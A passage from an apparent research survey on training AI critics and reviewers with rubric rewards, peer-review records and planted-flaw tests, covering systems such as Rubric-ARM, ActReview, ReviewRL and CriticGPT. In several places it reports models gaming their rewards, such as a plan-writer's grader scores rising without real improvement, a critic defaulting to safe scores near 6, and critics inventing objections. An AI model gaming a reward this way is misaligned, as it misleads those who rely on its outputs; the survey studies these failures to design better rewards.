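*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) replaces the sum of the verdicts with a statistical model that treats them as evidence of one underlying quality. This raised the average score across several rubric benchmarks by 1.7 points. But the method assumes that all the criteria reflect the same quality. If clarity, specificity and helpfulness rise together in critiques while correctness varies independently, the model may treat correctness as a poor indicator of that quality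 and give it little weight.

### Where the criteria come from

In the HealthBench experiment, criteria written by physicians worked no better than those a model wrote from reference answers. Using a model avoids the expense of expert criteria, but someone still has to supply the reference answers.

Models can also learn to write criteria from human preferences between pairs of responses. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes Rubric-ARM, a system of two 8-billion-parameter models trained alternately. The first reads the prompt and writes criteria, and the second uses the criteria to choose between two responses. Both earn a reward when the choice matches the human preference.

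Rubric-ARM is trained with reinforcement learning to write criteria for a prompt and judge responses against them. Its average score across a set of benchmarks was 74.8, compared with 70.1 for a similar system without the reinforcement learning. In one test prompt, a description of the suffering that wars cause is followed by the question of whether a thumb war is violent. An earlier judge model chose a response about armed conflict. Rubric-ARM's first criterion was that the response must address thumb wars, and it chose the correct response.

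However, this reward depends only on whether the criteria predict people's choices. If readers preferred fluent false objections to awkward correct ones, the first model would learn to write criteria that favour fluency.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, start from human critiques. Their model compares two answers to a question, writes a critique of both and picks the better answer. For 12,000 such comparisons, the researchers had critiques by people, which a teacher model turned into key points that a good critique should cover. Another model then learned to write key points for 48,000 comparisons that came with only a preferred answer. A verifier checks whether a new critique matches each key point, misses it or gets it wrong. If m, u and e are the numbers in these three groups, the critique's score is

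2m / (2m + u + 2e).

The model receives a reward of 1 plus a multiple of this score if it picks the preferred answer, and 0 if it picks the other one. Rewarding key points made the critiques more reliable, as measured by their agreement with the main arguments of human critiques. In a 12-billion-parameter model, 17.1% of correct choices came with an unreliable critique, compared with 25.8% without this part of the reward.

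The formula counts only the listed key points, so it does not penalize false objections about other matters, even though it seems to balance completeness against accuracy. A critique that matches three of four points and misses the fourth scores 6/7, or 0.86, whether or not it also makes five false objections about other matters.

Criteria can also come from experts' comments on drafts, though so far these have helped little with research proposals. In *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026) had a model derive criteria from past comments, then predict what a reviewer would write about a marked passage. They scored each prediction from 0 to 10 for agreement with the real comment. The criteria raised the average score from 7.98 to 8.71 for essays. For research proposals, the average rose only from 3.00 to 3.42, a difference no larger than the variation between runs.

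### Training models to write research plans

Published papers provide plenty of criteria, since each describes a problem and a solution. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) used criteria from papers to train models that write research plans.

A language model read each paper and extracted up to three candidate tasks, each consisting of a research goal, criteria for a good plan and a summary of the paper's own solution. A second model picked the best candidate and cut its criteria from 15 to 10. For machine learning, this produced 6,872 training goals and 685 test goals. One test goal is to find a way to improve the documentation that language models rely on when they use software tools. Some of its criteria repeat requirements from the goal, such as full automation, while others are implicit requirements, such as a rule for when to stop revising.

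Qwen3-30B writes the plans and is given only the goal. A frozen copy of it grades each plan and is also given the criteria and the paper's solution, which should make grading easier than writing. For each criterion, the grader finds the relevant part of the plan and lists any of seven general guidelines that this part violates. The guidelines require, for example, that a plan be specific, have no overlooked flaws and avoid unnecessary cost. A criterion counts as met only if the grader finds no violation. The reward is the share of criteria met, minus a penalty if the plan is longer than 750 words.

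The guidelines resemble ProRubric's groups in that one violation cancels the credit for a criterion. Goel and colleagues tested the parts of the method on a smaller model, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge. The model's plans met 12.0% of the criteria before training and 29.7% after training with the full method. They met 20.9% after training with the guidelines alone and 19.8% with the specific criteria alone. Training the model to imitate the papers' solutions reduced the share to 3.4%.

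For the main test, 25 machine learning experts compared plans by the trained and untrained models for 100 research goals. Three experts judged each pair of plans, and each had 45 minutes to do so. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time and gave its plans an average score of 7.89 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for the untrained model's. The trained model won 77.1% of comparisons on meeting the requirements and 72.5% on soundness, but only 43.7% on clarity of execution and 36.4% on feasibility.

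A weakness in the grader probably caused the loss on feasibility. During training, the grader's efficiency scores for the plans rose while Claude Sonnet 4's fell. After about 120 steps, the grader's overall score kept rising without a matching rise in Claude's, so the researchers used the model from step 100. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies this kind of divergence.

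The experts preferred the trained model's plans on average, but their choices are weak evidence about which plan was better for any single goal. All three experts agreed on 33 of the 100 goals, and chose the trained model's plan for 31 of them. If each expert independently had a 70% chance of preferring the trained model's plan on every goal, we would expect about 34 unanimous choices for the trained model and 3 for the untrained one. Ignoring ties, the experts therefore agreed about as often as they would have with no shared view of which goals the training had helped with. There was some common signal, since the majority verdict of three leading models matched the experts' consensus better than chance (κ = 0.30). Still, training a critic requires a reward that can rank individual critiques, and these figures give little reason to expect one.

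The experts also rated 84% of the extracted criteria as at least necessary for a good plan. This is a good result for automatic extraction, but it doesn't show how many necessary criteria the extraction missed.

### PaperGym: the rubric as a guide and a reward

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *PaperGym*, found that a model could earn part of a rubric reward by repeating the question. They asked a language model which criteria it could infer from the question alone, and it could infer 31.29% of those for the machine learning goals of Goel and colleagues. For their own dataset of 20,000 tasks, they based each question on a paper's goal and background and the criteria on its method and experiments, which lowered the share to 3.73%. A criterion that repeats the question can still be useful, because a good plan has to meet the stated requirements.

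Training uses each rubric twice. In the first stage, the model writes a plan while another copy of it, the teacher, is given the same text plus the rubric. Training moves the model's probabilities for each next word towards the teacher's, so the model gets feedback based on the rubric throughout the plan. In the second stage, GRPO rewards finished plans, with 70% of the weight on the task's own criteria and 30% on general ones.

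Training in both stages raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average score on five benchmarks from 33.74 to 38.55, while either stage alone raised it to about 35.9. Training the model to imitate the reference solutions lowered its score to 32.79. According to Wang and colleagues, this happened because imitation teaches only one of the many valid plans for a research question.

The quality of the rubrics mattered too. When Qwen3-8B wrote them instead of the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a small model's score on one benchmark fell from 14.16 to 12.16. However, DeepSeek-V4-Flash also measured the leakage and scored the benchmarks, so some of the improvement may reflect that model's scoring biases.

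### What changes for a critic

A judge can grade a plan mostly by checking whether it contains certain things, such as a control group or a stopping rule, but has to check an objection against the position text as well, and sometimes against facts that neither the critique nor the position text mentions. Superfluous material also does more harm in a critique than in a plan, because a false objection may lead an author to spoil a sound argument, while an unnecessary safeguard wastes time.

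A few experiments use rubrics to train critics. *ActReview* (2026), for example, uses them to reward a model that writes peer reviews. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) trains an 8-billion-parameter critic whose comments help another model revise creative writing and research reports. A judge model rates each critique from 1 to 10 on specificity, actionability, priority, faithfulness, coverage and constructiveness, and the average of the six ratings is one of the critic's rewards.

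Faithfulness is the only one of these criteria that directly targets invented problems. A critique that scores 1 on faithfulness and 9 on everything else averages 7.7, so it beats an accurate but plain critique that scores 7 on everything.

Revising with this critic's comments raised the score on a writing benchmark by 1.90 points. Revising without any critique raised it by 0.97, so the comments accounted for about half of the gain. For a second reward, the judge also used the revision to assess whether the critique identified a real weakness, whether the writer followed the advice and whether the targeted aspect improved. Revising with comments from a critic trained with this reward raised the score by 2.78 points.

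This shows that the second reward produced comments that were more useful for writing, but not that the objections were correct, since the judge decided what counted as a real weakness and the benchmark scored only the revised text. The second reward also favours advice that the writer can carry out, so it undervalues a correct objection to a plan that can't be saved, as other rewards based on revision do.

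### Two critiques under one rubric

The honesty proposal described earlier, which would train a model to predict the results of evaluations newer than its training data, shows what a rubric can and can't do. Suppose two critics write:

The plan assumes that existing evaluations measure honesty. If they don't, the model will learn to predict scores on flawed tests, and the experiments it designs may have the same flaws.

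> **B.** The model may have seen these evaluation results during training. It could then predict them from memory without learning what makes a model honest. The team should test it on unpublished results.

Critique A is correct, but critique B overlooks the restriction to newer evaluations. *Exposía* (2026) includes guidelines for grading feedback on research proposals, which deduct a point when a reviewer overlooks important details and so makes an unnecessary criticism, as B does. The table scores both critiques on an invented rubric, with weights like those of Gunjal and colleagues. The last column shows the verdicts of a judge who misses the restriction.

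| Criterion | Weight | A | B | B, if the judge is fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies a specific assumption or step | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Explains how the alleged flaw would defeat the plan's aim | 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The flaw exists in the proposal as written | 1.0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Suggests a remedy | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Is clear | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Reward** | | **0.92** | **0.73** | **1.00** |

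The third criterion favours A, the fourth favours B, and the other three favour neither. A judge that misses the restriction therefore gives B a perfect score. If the same judge also doubts that A's flaw is real, perhaps because it has no view on what existing evaluations measure, A's reward falls to 0.65.

Giving the third criterion more weight, or giving no reward to a critique that fails it, would help only if the judge assessed that criterion correctly. With the second change, an informed judge would give B a reward of 0, but a fooled judge would still give it 1.

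In this case, the text could help a judge. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) describes a checker that, whenever it rejects a reviewer's criticism, must quote at least eight words from the paper to support the rejection. A program then confirms that the quoted words are in the paper. The proposal's restriction to newer evaluations is long enough to be quoted in this way to refute B.

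Such a check works well when a critic claims something is missing. It can't settle A, because no sentence in the proposal can establish what existing evaluations measure. It would also fail on the is–ought critique that LMCA's experts rejected, because there the critic misread a premise.

### Criteria for one particular text

A natural reply is that the rubric in the table is too generic. An expert who has studied the honesty proposal could write criteria for critiques of this text alone:

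- the critique questions whether existing evaluations measure honesty (weight 1.0);
- it explains what the model would learn if they don't (0.7);
- it avoids the claim that the model could have memorised the results (0.9).

Critique A now gets a reward of 1 and critique B gets 0. The judge only has to recognise points that the expert has already assessed, which even a small model might do reliably. This fits Gunjal and colleagues' finding that rubrics help small judge models most. The expert has to write the criteria only once per proposal, and the judge can then score any number of critiques.

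The rubric gives no credit for a good objection that the expert did not think of. Suppose critique C objects that a model may be good at predicting the results of experiments but bad at designing them. This objection is reasonable, but C scores only 0.9/2.6, or 0.35, for avoiding the memorisation claim. Critique D, which complains only about the proposal's title, gets the same score. If a GRPO group contains C, D and two critiques like A, the advantages of C and D are both −1, so training discourages them equally.

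A rubric extracted from a single paper would often have this gap. If the paper's authors never considered that prediction and design might be different skills, the paper contains nothing to extract that criterion from. Criteria based on admitted limitations have another weakness, because a critic could earn the reward by repeating what the authors admitted, as some models probably did under GEM.

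*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, argues that when many answers are valid, errors are easier to list than good answers. This supports listing the false objections a critic often makes, such as the one about memorisation, as pitfalls. But a critic in training could start making false objections that nobody has listed. The survey also reports that on expert legal tasks, comparing two responses directly worked much better than scoring them with rubrics.

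Developers can find criteria missing from a rubric by examining responses to the task. In *Rubricon* (2026), a reviewer model lists what is missing from a response that already satisfies the rubric. Another model turns these omissions into new criteria, except those that matter to only one way of solving the task. *RubricCraft* (2026) recommends checking a rubric against several different attempts at the task, because differences between them reveal gaps that can't be seen from the rubric alone.

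For critics, this could mean having several models criticise the same proposal and asking an expert to assess every objection missing from the rubric. Correct objections would become new criteria, and false ones would become new pitfalls. The expert would have to judge each new objection from scratch, but the verdict would apply to every later critique that raised the same objection.

Until the expert gives a verdict, the safest choice may be to leave critiques with unlisted objections out of the GRPO group. Training would then not discourage critique C, but it also would not reward the critic for finding more objections like the one in C.

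## Training experiments that draw rewards from peer review records

Asking experts to assess every new objection is expensive, but reviewers for machine learning conferences have already criticised tens of thousands of papers in public. The website OpenReview publishes submissions with their reviews, scores, authors' replies (rebuttals), subsequent discussion, decisions and any revised versions. Su, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate*, collected 184,857 pairs of reviews and rebuttals from three conferences.

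A critic rewarded only for similarity to a human review would learn to raise the objections that reviewers usually raise. A common but mistaken objection would earn more than a correct one that the reviewer missed, as can also happen under peer prediction. Unlike peer prediction, this reward doesn't correct for agreement that comes from habit, so it would also favor remarks that fit almost any paper.

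Scores contain less information than written reviews. A critic rewarded only for predicting a paper's score doesn't need to write any objections, and if it does, the reward is the same whether they are true or false. An acceptance decision is a single yes or no, and it also depends on the rebuttal, the discussion and how many papers the conference can take.

Rebuttals and revisions look more useful because authors respond to particular objections. They may admit a fault, explain why the reviewer is mistaken or add a missing experiment. But if every promised or completed change earned a reward, the critic would learn to request changes that authors readily agree to, whether or not the paper needs them.

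The systems below all combine several rewards. None of them uses acceptance decisions or revised papers.

### Covering the expected topics

In *REMOR*, Taechoyotin and Acuna (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate human reviews from the conference ICLR, then trained it further with GRPO. The reward has nine components. Eight are the shares of a review's sentences that a classifier labels as covering criticism, examples, importance, methods, praise, presentation, results and suggestions. The ninth, METEOR, measures the overlap in wording between the review and the paper.

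One sentence can count towards several aspects. If a critic writes that a paper is well presented but lacks a baseline, it can earn credit for praise, presentation and criticism, even if the paper includes the baseline.

With all nine components weighted equally, the trained model, REMOR-U, earned more than twice the average reward of human reviews. Training raised the score it was meant to raise, but no human readers compared the reviews. On test papers from several conferences, REMOR-U scored 0.466 for praise and 0.273 for criticism.

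Taechoyotin and Acuna derived a second set of weights from 130 comparisons in which people had picked the better of two reviews. In the best-fitting version, METEOR received 8.67 out of a total of nine, suggestions 0.16 and importance 0.11. Criticism received 0.01, the minimum the researchers set for every component so that none would drop out. They concluded that human preferences do not favour criticism, probably because people see it as a negative.

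If this is right, training a critic on readers' votes would give it little reward for criticising. The finding would also fit the low ratings that NeurIPS authors gave to reviews recommending rejection. But the evidence is weak, because the best fit predicted people's choices only moderately well, with an F1 score of 0.55, and two other fitting methods gave criticism the second-largest weight. METEOR also tends to rise with length, because a longer review can repeat more of the paper. Its very large weight may therefore partly reflect the preference for long reviews that the NeurIPS padding trial found.

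REMOR-H, the model trained with weights derived from human votes, wrote reviews that Taechoyotin and Acuna themselves found too long, redundant and hard to understand. They judged REMOR-U to be better, so in this case the human-derived weights made the reviews worse.

*REM-CTX* (Taechoyotin and Acuna, 2026), a later system, keeps the nine reward components and adds two more. Language models supply the critic with descriptions of the paper's figures and an assessment of its novelty. One new reward is the share of the critic's sentences about figures that agree with the descriptions, and the other is the share of its sentences about novelty that agree with the assessment. A critic that writes only one sentence on either topic gets full marks for it if that sentence agrees. If the assessment wrongly calls a method new, a critic that correctly points to an earlier paper loses reward.

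This system had the highest total coverage score of the seven the researchers compared. But criticism was the only component that fell during training, and it tended to fall as praise and agreement with the novelty assessment rose. An equally weighted sum allows this because a sentence of praise counts as much as a sentence of criticism.

It is also unclear whether each new reward improved its target. Taechoyotin and Acuna report that each did, but agreement on novelty was 0.56 with both rewards and 0.58 with neither. Agreement on figures was higher with only the novelty reward (0.58) than with only the figure reward (0.56).

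### Agreeing with the reviewers' scores

Zeng, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *ReviewRL*, trained a model that writes a review and gives the paper a score from 1 to 10. Half of its reward depends mainly on how close this score, ŝ, is to the human average s:

exp(−(s − ŝ)²/2σ²),

with deductions for missing parts of the review. The other half is 1 if a judge model prefers the review to a reference review, such as a summary of the paper's human reviews, and 0 if it doesn't.

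Zeng and colleagues also trained a model without the judge's half of the reward, leaving only agreement on scores. A second judge model, which played no part in training, rated the reviews' analytical depth on a five-point scale. The rating was 3.99 before reinforcement learning, 3.96 after training on the scores alone and 4.18 after training with the full reward. They describe the reviews produced after scores-only training as overly generic.

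When the researchers skipped the initial training on example reviews, the model gave nearly every paper a score of about 6. This is a safe guess because so many papers average between 5 and 6. If σ were 1, a critic that always answered 5.5 would earn a reward of at least 0.88 on each of these papers without reading any of them. Training on more papers with extreme scores helped only partly, and the scores spread out properly only when the researchers combined this with the initial training.

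With the full setup, the rank correlation between the model's scores and the human averages rose from 0.34 to 0.63 on 472 ICLR 2025 papers. The judge also rated the reviews' claims as more correct, with the rating rising from 4.18 to 4.52. But no person checked those claims, and any improvement in them seems to have come from the judge's half of the reward.

In *ProReviewer*, Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) focused on how the critic reads. Their 8-billion-parameter critic opens a paper one section at a time and keeps a log of claims to verify, open questions and notes. For example, it records a gap if the introduction includes a claim of robustness across domains but the experiments cover only one. The critic must cite log entries for every strength and weakness in its final review.

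The reward has four components:

- a penalty for each invalid step, such as citing a log entry that doesn't exist or finishing before reading all the main sections;
- the share of four required items that the review contains, namely a summary, a strength, a weakness and a score;
- a judge model's ratings of technical depth and of how well the review's points refer to the paper;
- agreement with the human average, calculated as 1 − |ŝ − s|/9.

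On 1,000 papers from ICLR 2026, the critic averaged 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines four qualities of the review with agreement on the score. The researchers' own version of ReviewRL averaged 0.49. Since both systems used the same base model, training stages and reward functions, Fang and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how the critic works. Replacing the log with ordinary free-form reasoning lowered the critic's average to 0.35.

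In blind comparisons on 50 papers, five experienced reviewers preferred the critic to every competitor for its depth, its usefulness in revision and its reference to the text. It also found more planted errors than models trained only to imitate reviews, which found almost none.

People can use the log to check part of the critic's work. Two people examined 120 points from the critic's reviews of 30 papers. They found that 98.3% of the points followed from the log entries cited for them, and that 87.2% of those entries were true to the paper. Both conditions held for 84.2% of the points. Typical failures were numbers read from the wrong row or column of a table and explanations that the paper never gave.

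No system described so far checks correctness more directly than this one, but its check covers only the facts behind an objection. The is–ought critique that LMCA's experts rejected would pass, because it reported the premise's wording correctly.

### Similarity to human reviews and real citations

Su and colleagues left scores out of their reward. The public scores are usually the final ones, which reviewers may have changed after reading the rebuttal, so a score may no longer match the review that first came with it. (ProReviewer avoids this problem by using initial scores.)

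Their critic, InternReviewer, is a 30-billion-parameter model that can search a database of 593,092 computer science papers. Part of its reward comes from POLAR-7B, a small scoring model that compares each review with a human review of the same paper. The rest comes from fixed rules. The review must have the right sections and a reasonable length, the critic must search a moderate number of times, and the citations in the text must match the reference list. Every reference must also be a paper that the critic's search returned, and a single invented reference carries a one-point penalty.

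The table shows each part of the reward before and after training, calculated from the published test results.

| Part of the reward | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to a human review | −0.46 | −0.18 |
| Sections and length | 1.49 | 1.50 |
| Number of searches | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Citations match the reference list | −0.93 | 0.79 |
| References come from the search | −0.82 | 0.86 |
| **Total** | **0.05** | **3.97** |

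The two citation rules account for about 87% of the increase and similarity to human reviews for about 7%. This makes sense, because a program can check citations reliably, and a model can quickly learn to pass such a check. But the check only shows that the critic found the cited paper, not that the paper supports the objection.

Human judges preferred InternReviewer's reviews to human-written ones in 85% of comparisons. The figure was 80% for the untrained model and 90% for GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. All the percentages in this part of the study are multiples of five, which would fit 20 comparisons per system. If there were 20, InternReviewer won only one more than the untrained model. Training clearly reduced invented references, but there is little sign that it improved the objections.

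### Rebuttals as hidden supervision

*ActReview*, published in September 2026, uses rebuttals to teach a critic to turn an objection into advice. A reviewer may complain that a paper needs more ablations, which are experiments that remove one component of a method to see what it contributes. In the rebuttal, the authors often say which component they removed in response.

The researchers used reviews and rebuttals for 15,819 papers from three conferences. GPT-5.4, another OpenAI model, split each review into single weaknesses and matched each one with the passage of the rebuttal that answered it, which produced about 40,000 pairs. The model then rewrote each pair as if it were part of the original review, with a claim about what is wrong and suggestions about what to change, where and how. The critic learns from the rewritten text without seeing the rebuttal. Two annotators checked 500 of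 the rewritten examples, with a third person settling disagreements, and 84.8% were judged acceptable.

One risk of this method is that the rewriting can turn a rebuttal's evidence into further advice, as one of the researchers' own examples shows. A reviewer complained that a paper used two training techniques, SIR and AIR, together without justifying the combination. The authors replied, among other things, that experiments in the paper and its appendix had already tested AIR as an addition to four existing methods. This was evidence against part of the complaint, but GPT-5.4 turned the exchange into three suggestions, one of which was to test AIR as an addition to several existing methods. If those experiments were in the original submission, the critic learned to request something that the paper already contained.

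The critic, an 8-billion-parameter model, first learned to imitate 90% of the rewritten examples. The researchers kept the other 10% for GRPO and had GPT-5.4 write a rubric for each weakness. They showed GPT-5.4 several of the critic's attempts alongside two good answers, so that the rubric could target mistakes the critic made. For one paper on three-dimensional shapes, the rubric gives credit for noticing that a toy experiment has no numerical results, and penalises stock complaints about missing ablations.

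Each rubric contains hard constraints and weighted requirements. The reward is 0 if a critique breaks a hard constraint, for instance by inventing content, addressing a different weakness or giving only generic advice. Otherwise it is

r = Σ wⱼ(sⱼ − 1)/4,

where sⱼ is the judge's score from 1 to 5 on requirement j and the weights wⱼ add up to 1. As with the rubric for the honesty proposal, giving no reward for an invented flaw helps only if the judge model notices that it is invented.

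Training with a separate rubric for each weakness raised the critic's actionability score the most. On a benchmark of 1,000 weaknesses, GPT-5.4 scored the critic at 65.2 before reinforcement learning, 64.1 after training with one fixed rubric for all papers, 72.4 after training on a judge's direct ratings, and 77.6 after training with the separate rubrics. GPT-5.4 also wrote the rubrics and supplied the rewards, which may have favoured the last method. However, when Claude and human judges compared the finished critic with three other systems, their results were similar to GPT-5.4's.

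### Better advice, similar accuracy

The clearest test used 50 newer papers. Reviewers who had not seen the existing reviews or rebuttals identified 175 weaknesses and labelled each with a category, such as missing theoretical justification. Each system received the paper and the category, then wrote a claim and a suggestion. Human raters scored the results from 0 to 2.

| Criterion | GPT-5.1, same format | *ActReview*, imitation only | *ActReview*, with GRPO |
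|---|---|---|---|
| The weakness is real | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.68 |
| The comment is technically correct | 1.64 | 1.61 | 1.66 |
| The suggestion would solve the problem | 1.23 | 1.51 | 1.70 |
| The comment is useful to the author | 1.34 | 1.61 | 1.68 |

Matching GPT-5.1, an older general-purpose model, in the first two rows is impressive for such a small model. But only the advice improved much with training. Human judges who compared the two systems directly on the main benchmark found them about equally accurate. They favoured the trained critic's claims on accuracy 49.6% of the time and its suggestions 51.3% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. They favoured it on actionability 56.3% of the time. The researchers list deeper technical judgement as unfinished work.

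Of the 175 comments by the trained critic, 28% contained some technical error, about the same as for the other systems. But the critic much more often made the error of presenting one possible revision as strictly necessary, in 17.1% of comments compared with 5.7% for GPT-5.1. Rebuttals may encourage this error, because they record what the authors did and rarely mention what else would have worked.

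The critic does more than copy typical rebuttals. The researchers picked 50 cases in which the authors' reply seemed inadequate. In one, the authors responded to doubts about a method's novelty and usefulness by promising a clearer explanation, while the critic recommended an ablation and a comparison with a standard method. The critic added something necessary to the authors' answer in 46% of the cases and chose a different remedy in another 20%. In 28%, it followed the authors' answer, which the raters decided was sufficient after all.

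### Saying nothing when nothing is wrong

The critic was told to answer "None" if a paper had no weakness in the given category, but it never saw an example where "None" was correct, because every training example used a weakness that reviewers had raised. To test whether it would answer "None" when it should, the researchers assembled 360 pairs of a paper and a category that none of the paper's reviewers had raised. GPT-5.4 had confirmed that each paper had no weakness in the paired category, and one of the researchers checked 29 of the pairs and agreed on 27.

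The trained critic correctly answered "None" in 78.3% of these cases, up from 71.4% before GRPO. GPT-5.1 did so in 31.4%, and DeepReviewer-14B, a model trained to imitate reviews, in 12.2%. The critic still produced a claim for 95.4% of the weaknesses that reviewers had raised, so it had not just become reluctant to object. The researchers think giving zero reward for invented content helped.

This is one of the more encouraging results in the field, since most of the rewards discussed so far give a critic no reason to stay silent. But the remaining errors would add up over a whole paper, because the critic has to consider all 17 categories in turn. Suppose a paper has real weaknesses in three of them. At the measured rates, the critic would report about 2.9 of those three and 3.0 of the other 14, so about half of its reports would be false alarms. GPT-5.1 would raise about 9.6 false alarms.

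The true rate of false alarms could be higher, because the researchers preferred to test categories unlike those the reviewers had raised, which a critic can dismiss more easily. They suggest adding examples where a weakness is absent to the training data and testing on categories closer to the ones reviewers raised.

### Concessions as a reward

*ActReview* uses rebuttals to work out what good advice would look like, as does RbtAct, an earlier system by some of the same researchers. *ActReview* doesn't reward the critic for objections that authors conceded. A more direct design would give a reward of 1 if the authors accept an objection or act on it. Authors know their own paper better than anyone, which seems to make them valuable judges.

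Authors reply to reviewers in order to get their paper accepted, so they may act on an objection even when it is wrong. Suppose acceptance is worth 100 days of work to them. A reviewer wrongly objects that their model may have memorised its test data, and asks for a check that takes two days. If the authors expect the check to raise their chance of acceptance by five percentage points, it is worth five days of work to them, so they will probably thank the reviewer and run it.

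Another reviewer correctly objects that the paper's main measurement is invalid. If the authors admit this, their chance of acceptance falls to nearly zero, a loss worth 40 days of work, so they have a strong incentive to dispute the objection as long as they can do so plausibly. They may also sincerely disagree, since they believed in the measurement enough to build a paper on it.

Here, when the authors judge the objections, they accept a false one more often than a correct one. In the break-even model, no penalty for rejected objections can then give the correct one a higher expected reward.

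Authors' concessions are probably more reliable for small factual faults. If a reviewer says that an equation has the wrong sign or that a setting is missing, the authors can check, and they lose little by admitting the mistake. Most of the weaknesses in the benchmark for *ActReview* are ones that authors can repair, because it includes only cases in which the rebuttal contained a concrete revision. It therefore leaves out unresolved disputes about novelty, deep conceptual disagreements and flaws beyond repair. Such objections often matter most when a critic is assessing philosophical arguments or alignment plans.

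The invented numbers above show only the direction of the incentives. To measure how authors behave, researchers could ask independent experts to rate a sample of objections without seeing the rebuttals, then compare how often authors conceded correct objections with how often they conceded mistaken ones. They would need to separate requests that are easy to satisfy from objections that threaten the paper's main claim, since an overall average could hide the problem.

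Some replies in peer review are better evidence than others of whether an objection was correct. When authors withdraw a theorem or narrow their main claim, they give up something they wanted to keep, so the objection was probably good. When a reviewer drops an objection after reading the rebuttal, it was probably mistaken, though some reviewers just tire of arguing. A reward could use only these two kinds of reply and ignore polite promises. Such replies would be much rarer than ordinary concessions, and the reward would still miss every correct objection that the authors successfully resisted.

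The training data for *ActReview* lack examples of false objections, which rebuttals could also supply. Authors often reply that the experiment a reviewer wants is already in the paper. A program could look for the passage in the original submission, to rule out later additions, and a judge model would only have to confirm that the passage answers the objection. The critic could then learn from thousands of real objections that were wrong when the reviewer made them. This would work for claims that something is missing, but not for disputes about whether an argument holds.

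## Tests with planted flaws and clean copies

Peer review records rarely show whether an objection was correct. Researchers can know the answer in advance if they plant a flaw in a sound text. Because they know what the flaw is and where it is, they can check whether a critic found it by comparing the critic's description with their own. The unaltered text, or clean copy, is the control. If it really is sound, every objection to it is a false positive.

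### The reward and a worked example

Suppose a critic reads the altered copy and the clean copy separately, without knowing which is which. A simple reward is

R = h − λn,

where h is 1 if the critic's objections to the altered copy include the planted flaw and 0 if they don't, n is the number of objections it makes to the clean copy, and λ is the penalty for each of these.

For example, the honesty proposal described earlier trains a model only on evaluations that are newer than the model's training data, so the objection that the model may have memorised the results is wrong. Deleting that restriction plants a flaw that makes the objection correct. The table shows what four critics would earn with λ = 1.

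| What the critic does | h | n | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises memorisation only where the restriction is missing | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always raises memorisation | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Never objects | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always objects that the evaluations may not measure honesty | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The critic that raises memorisation regardless of the text gets no more reward than one that stays silent. Without the clean copy, it would have got as much as the critic that reads the text. But the critic in the last row gets the lowest reward even though its objection is correct, because the supposedly clean copy was already flawed.

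If GRPO compares critiques of the clean copy only with one another, dividing by the standard deviation of their rewards cancels λ. Developers then have to control the balance another way, such as by changing the share of clean copies in the training set.

Some evidence suggests that finding errors needs a separate reward. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025) compares three rewards for a model that labels the sentences of an answer as correct or incorrect. The model got steadily better at identifying incorrect sentences only when the reward included a bonus for catching them and a penalty for missing them, and it got worse with the other two rewards.

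### CriticGPT and its successors

CriticGPT, OpenAI's critic of computer code, was an early use of planted flaws in training. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT. They described each bug as if they had found it in a code review, and were asked to check that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the broken code, and a model trained on these rankings supplied the reward. The reward still depended on people's opinions, but those people knew of a bug that a good critique had to mention.

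This knowledge seems to have helped. Raters agreed more often on which of two critiques was better when they had a description of a known bug. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse in automated tests on both natural and planted bugs.

CriticGPT caught more planted bugs than experienced contractors, who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. It also invented many more problems than they did. McAleese and colleagues found that the chance of catching a bug rises with the number of claims in a critique, and so does the chance of a false one. They made the trade-off adjustable by generating 28 candidate critiques and keeping the one with the highest value of

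reward model's score + b × number of passages criticised.

A larger b gives longer critiques that miss fewer bugs but report more that don't exist. The CriticGPT paper does not establish which setting would be best for training other models, because testing each one would have required a separate round of data collection. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's comments did better than the model alone at any setting, catching about as many bugs while inventing fewer.

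The critic also learned not to report kinds of bugs that people rarely planted, even though those bugs occurred in ordinary code.

McAleese and colleagues suggested that models could plant the flaws, and other researchers have since done so. This makes it practical to insert flaws into hundreds of research papers, though the main studies use them to test reviewers rather than train them. *CECOR* (2026) trains a model to correct factual claims, first on synthetic errors and then on real false claims, to prepare it for mistakes unlike the synthetic ones. The reward in the second stage is based partly on agreement with written evidence, and a philosophical argument has no comparable body of evidence.

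### An audit of twelve reviewers

The most detailed test with clean copies is *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026), which tested twelve reviewing systems on 15 recent preprints in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning. It used one clean copy of each preprint and three altered copies with four planted errors each. One astrophysics paper had too few equations for mathematical errors, so there were 357 errors in total.

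The errors were of four types, each at three levels of severity:

- citations, from a slightly misquoted value to a reversed conclusion;
- numbers, such as 140 galaxies in an abstract when the paper studies 14;
- mathematics, from a flipped sign in a minor term to a formula whose units don't match;
- general issues, from a typo to a contradiction between the abstract and the body.

Six of the twelve reviewing systems were made from three single models, each set up once with a one-sentence request for a referee report and once with detailed instructions. Two were versions of Claude Code, an agent that can run programs and fetch papers. Skepthical, the researchers' own system, combines models from three companies with programs that check equations and sums, and it always retrieves cited papers to check claims against them. The other three were publicly available reviewers.

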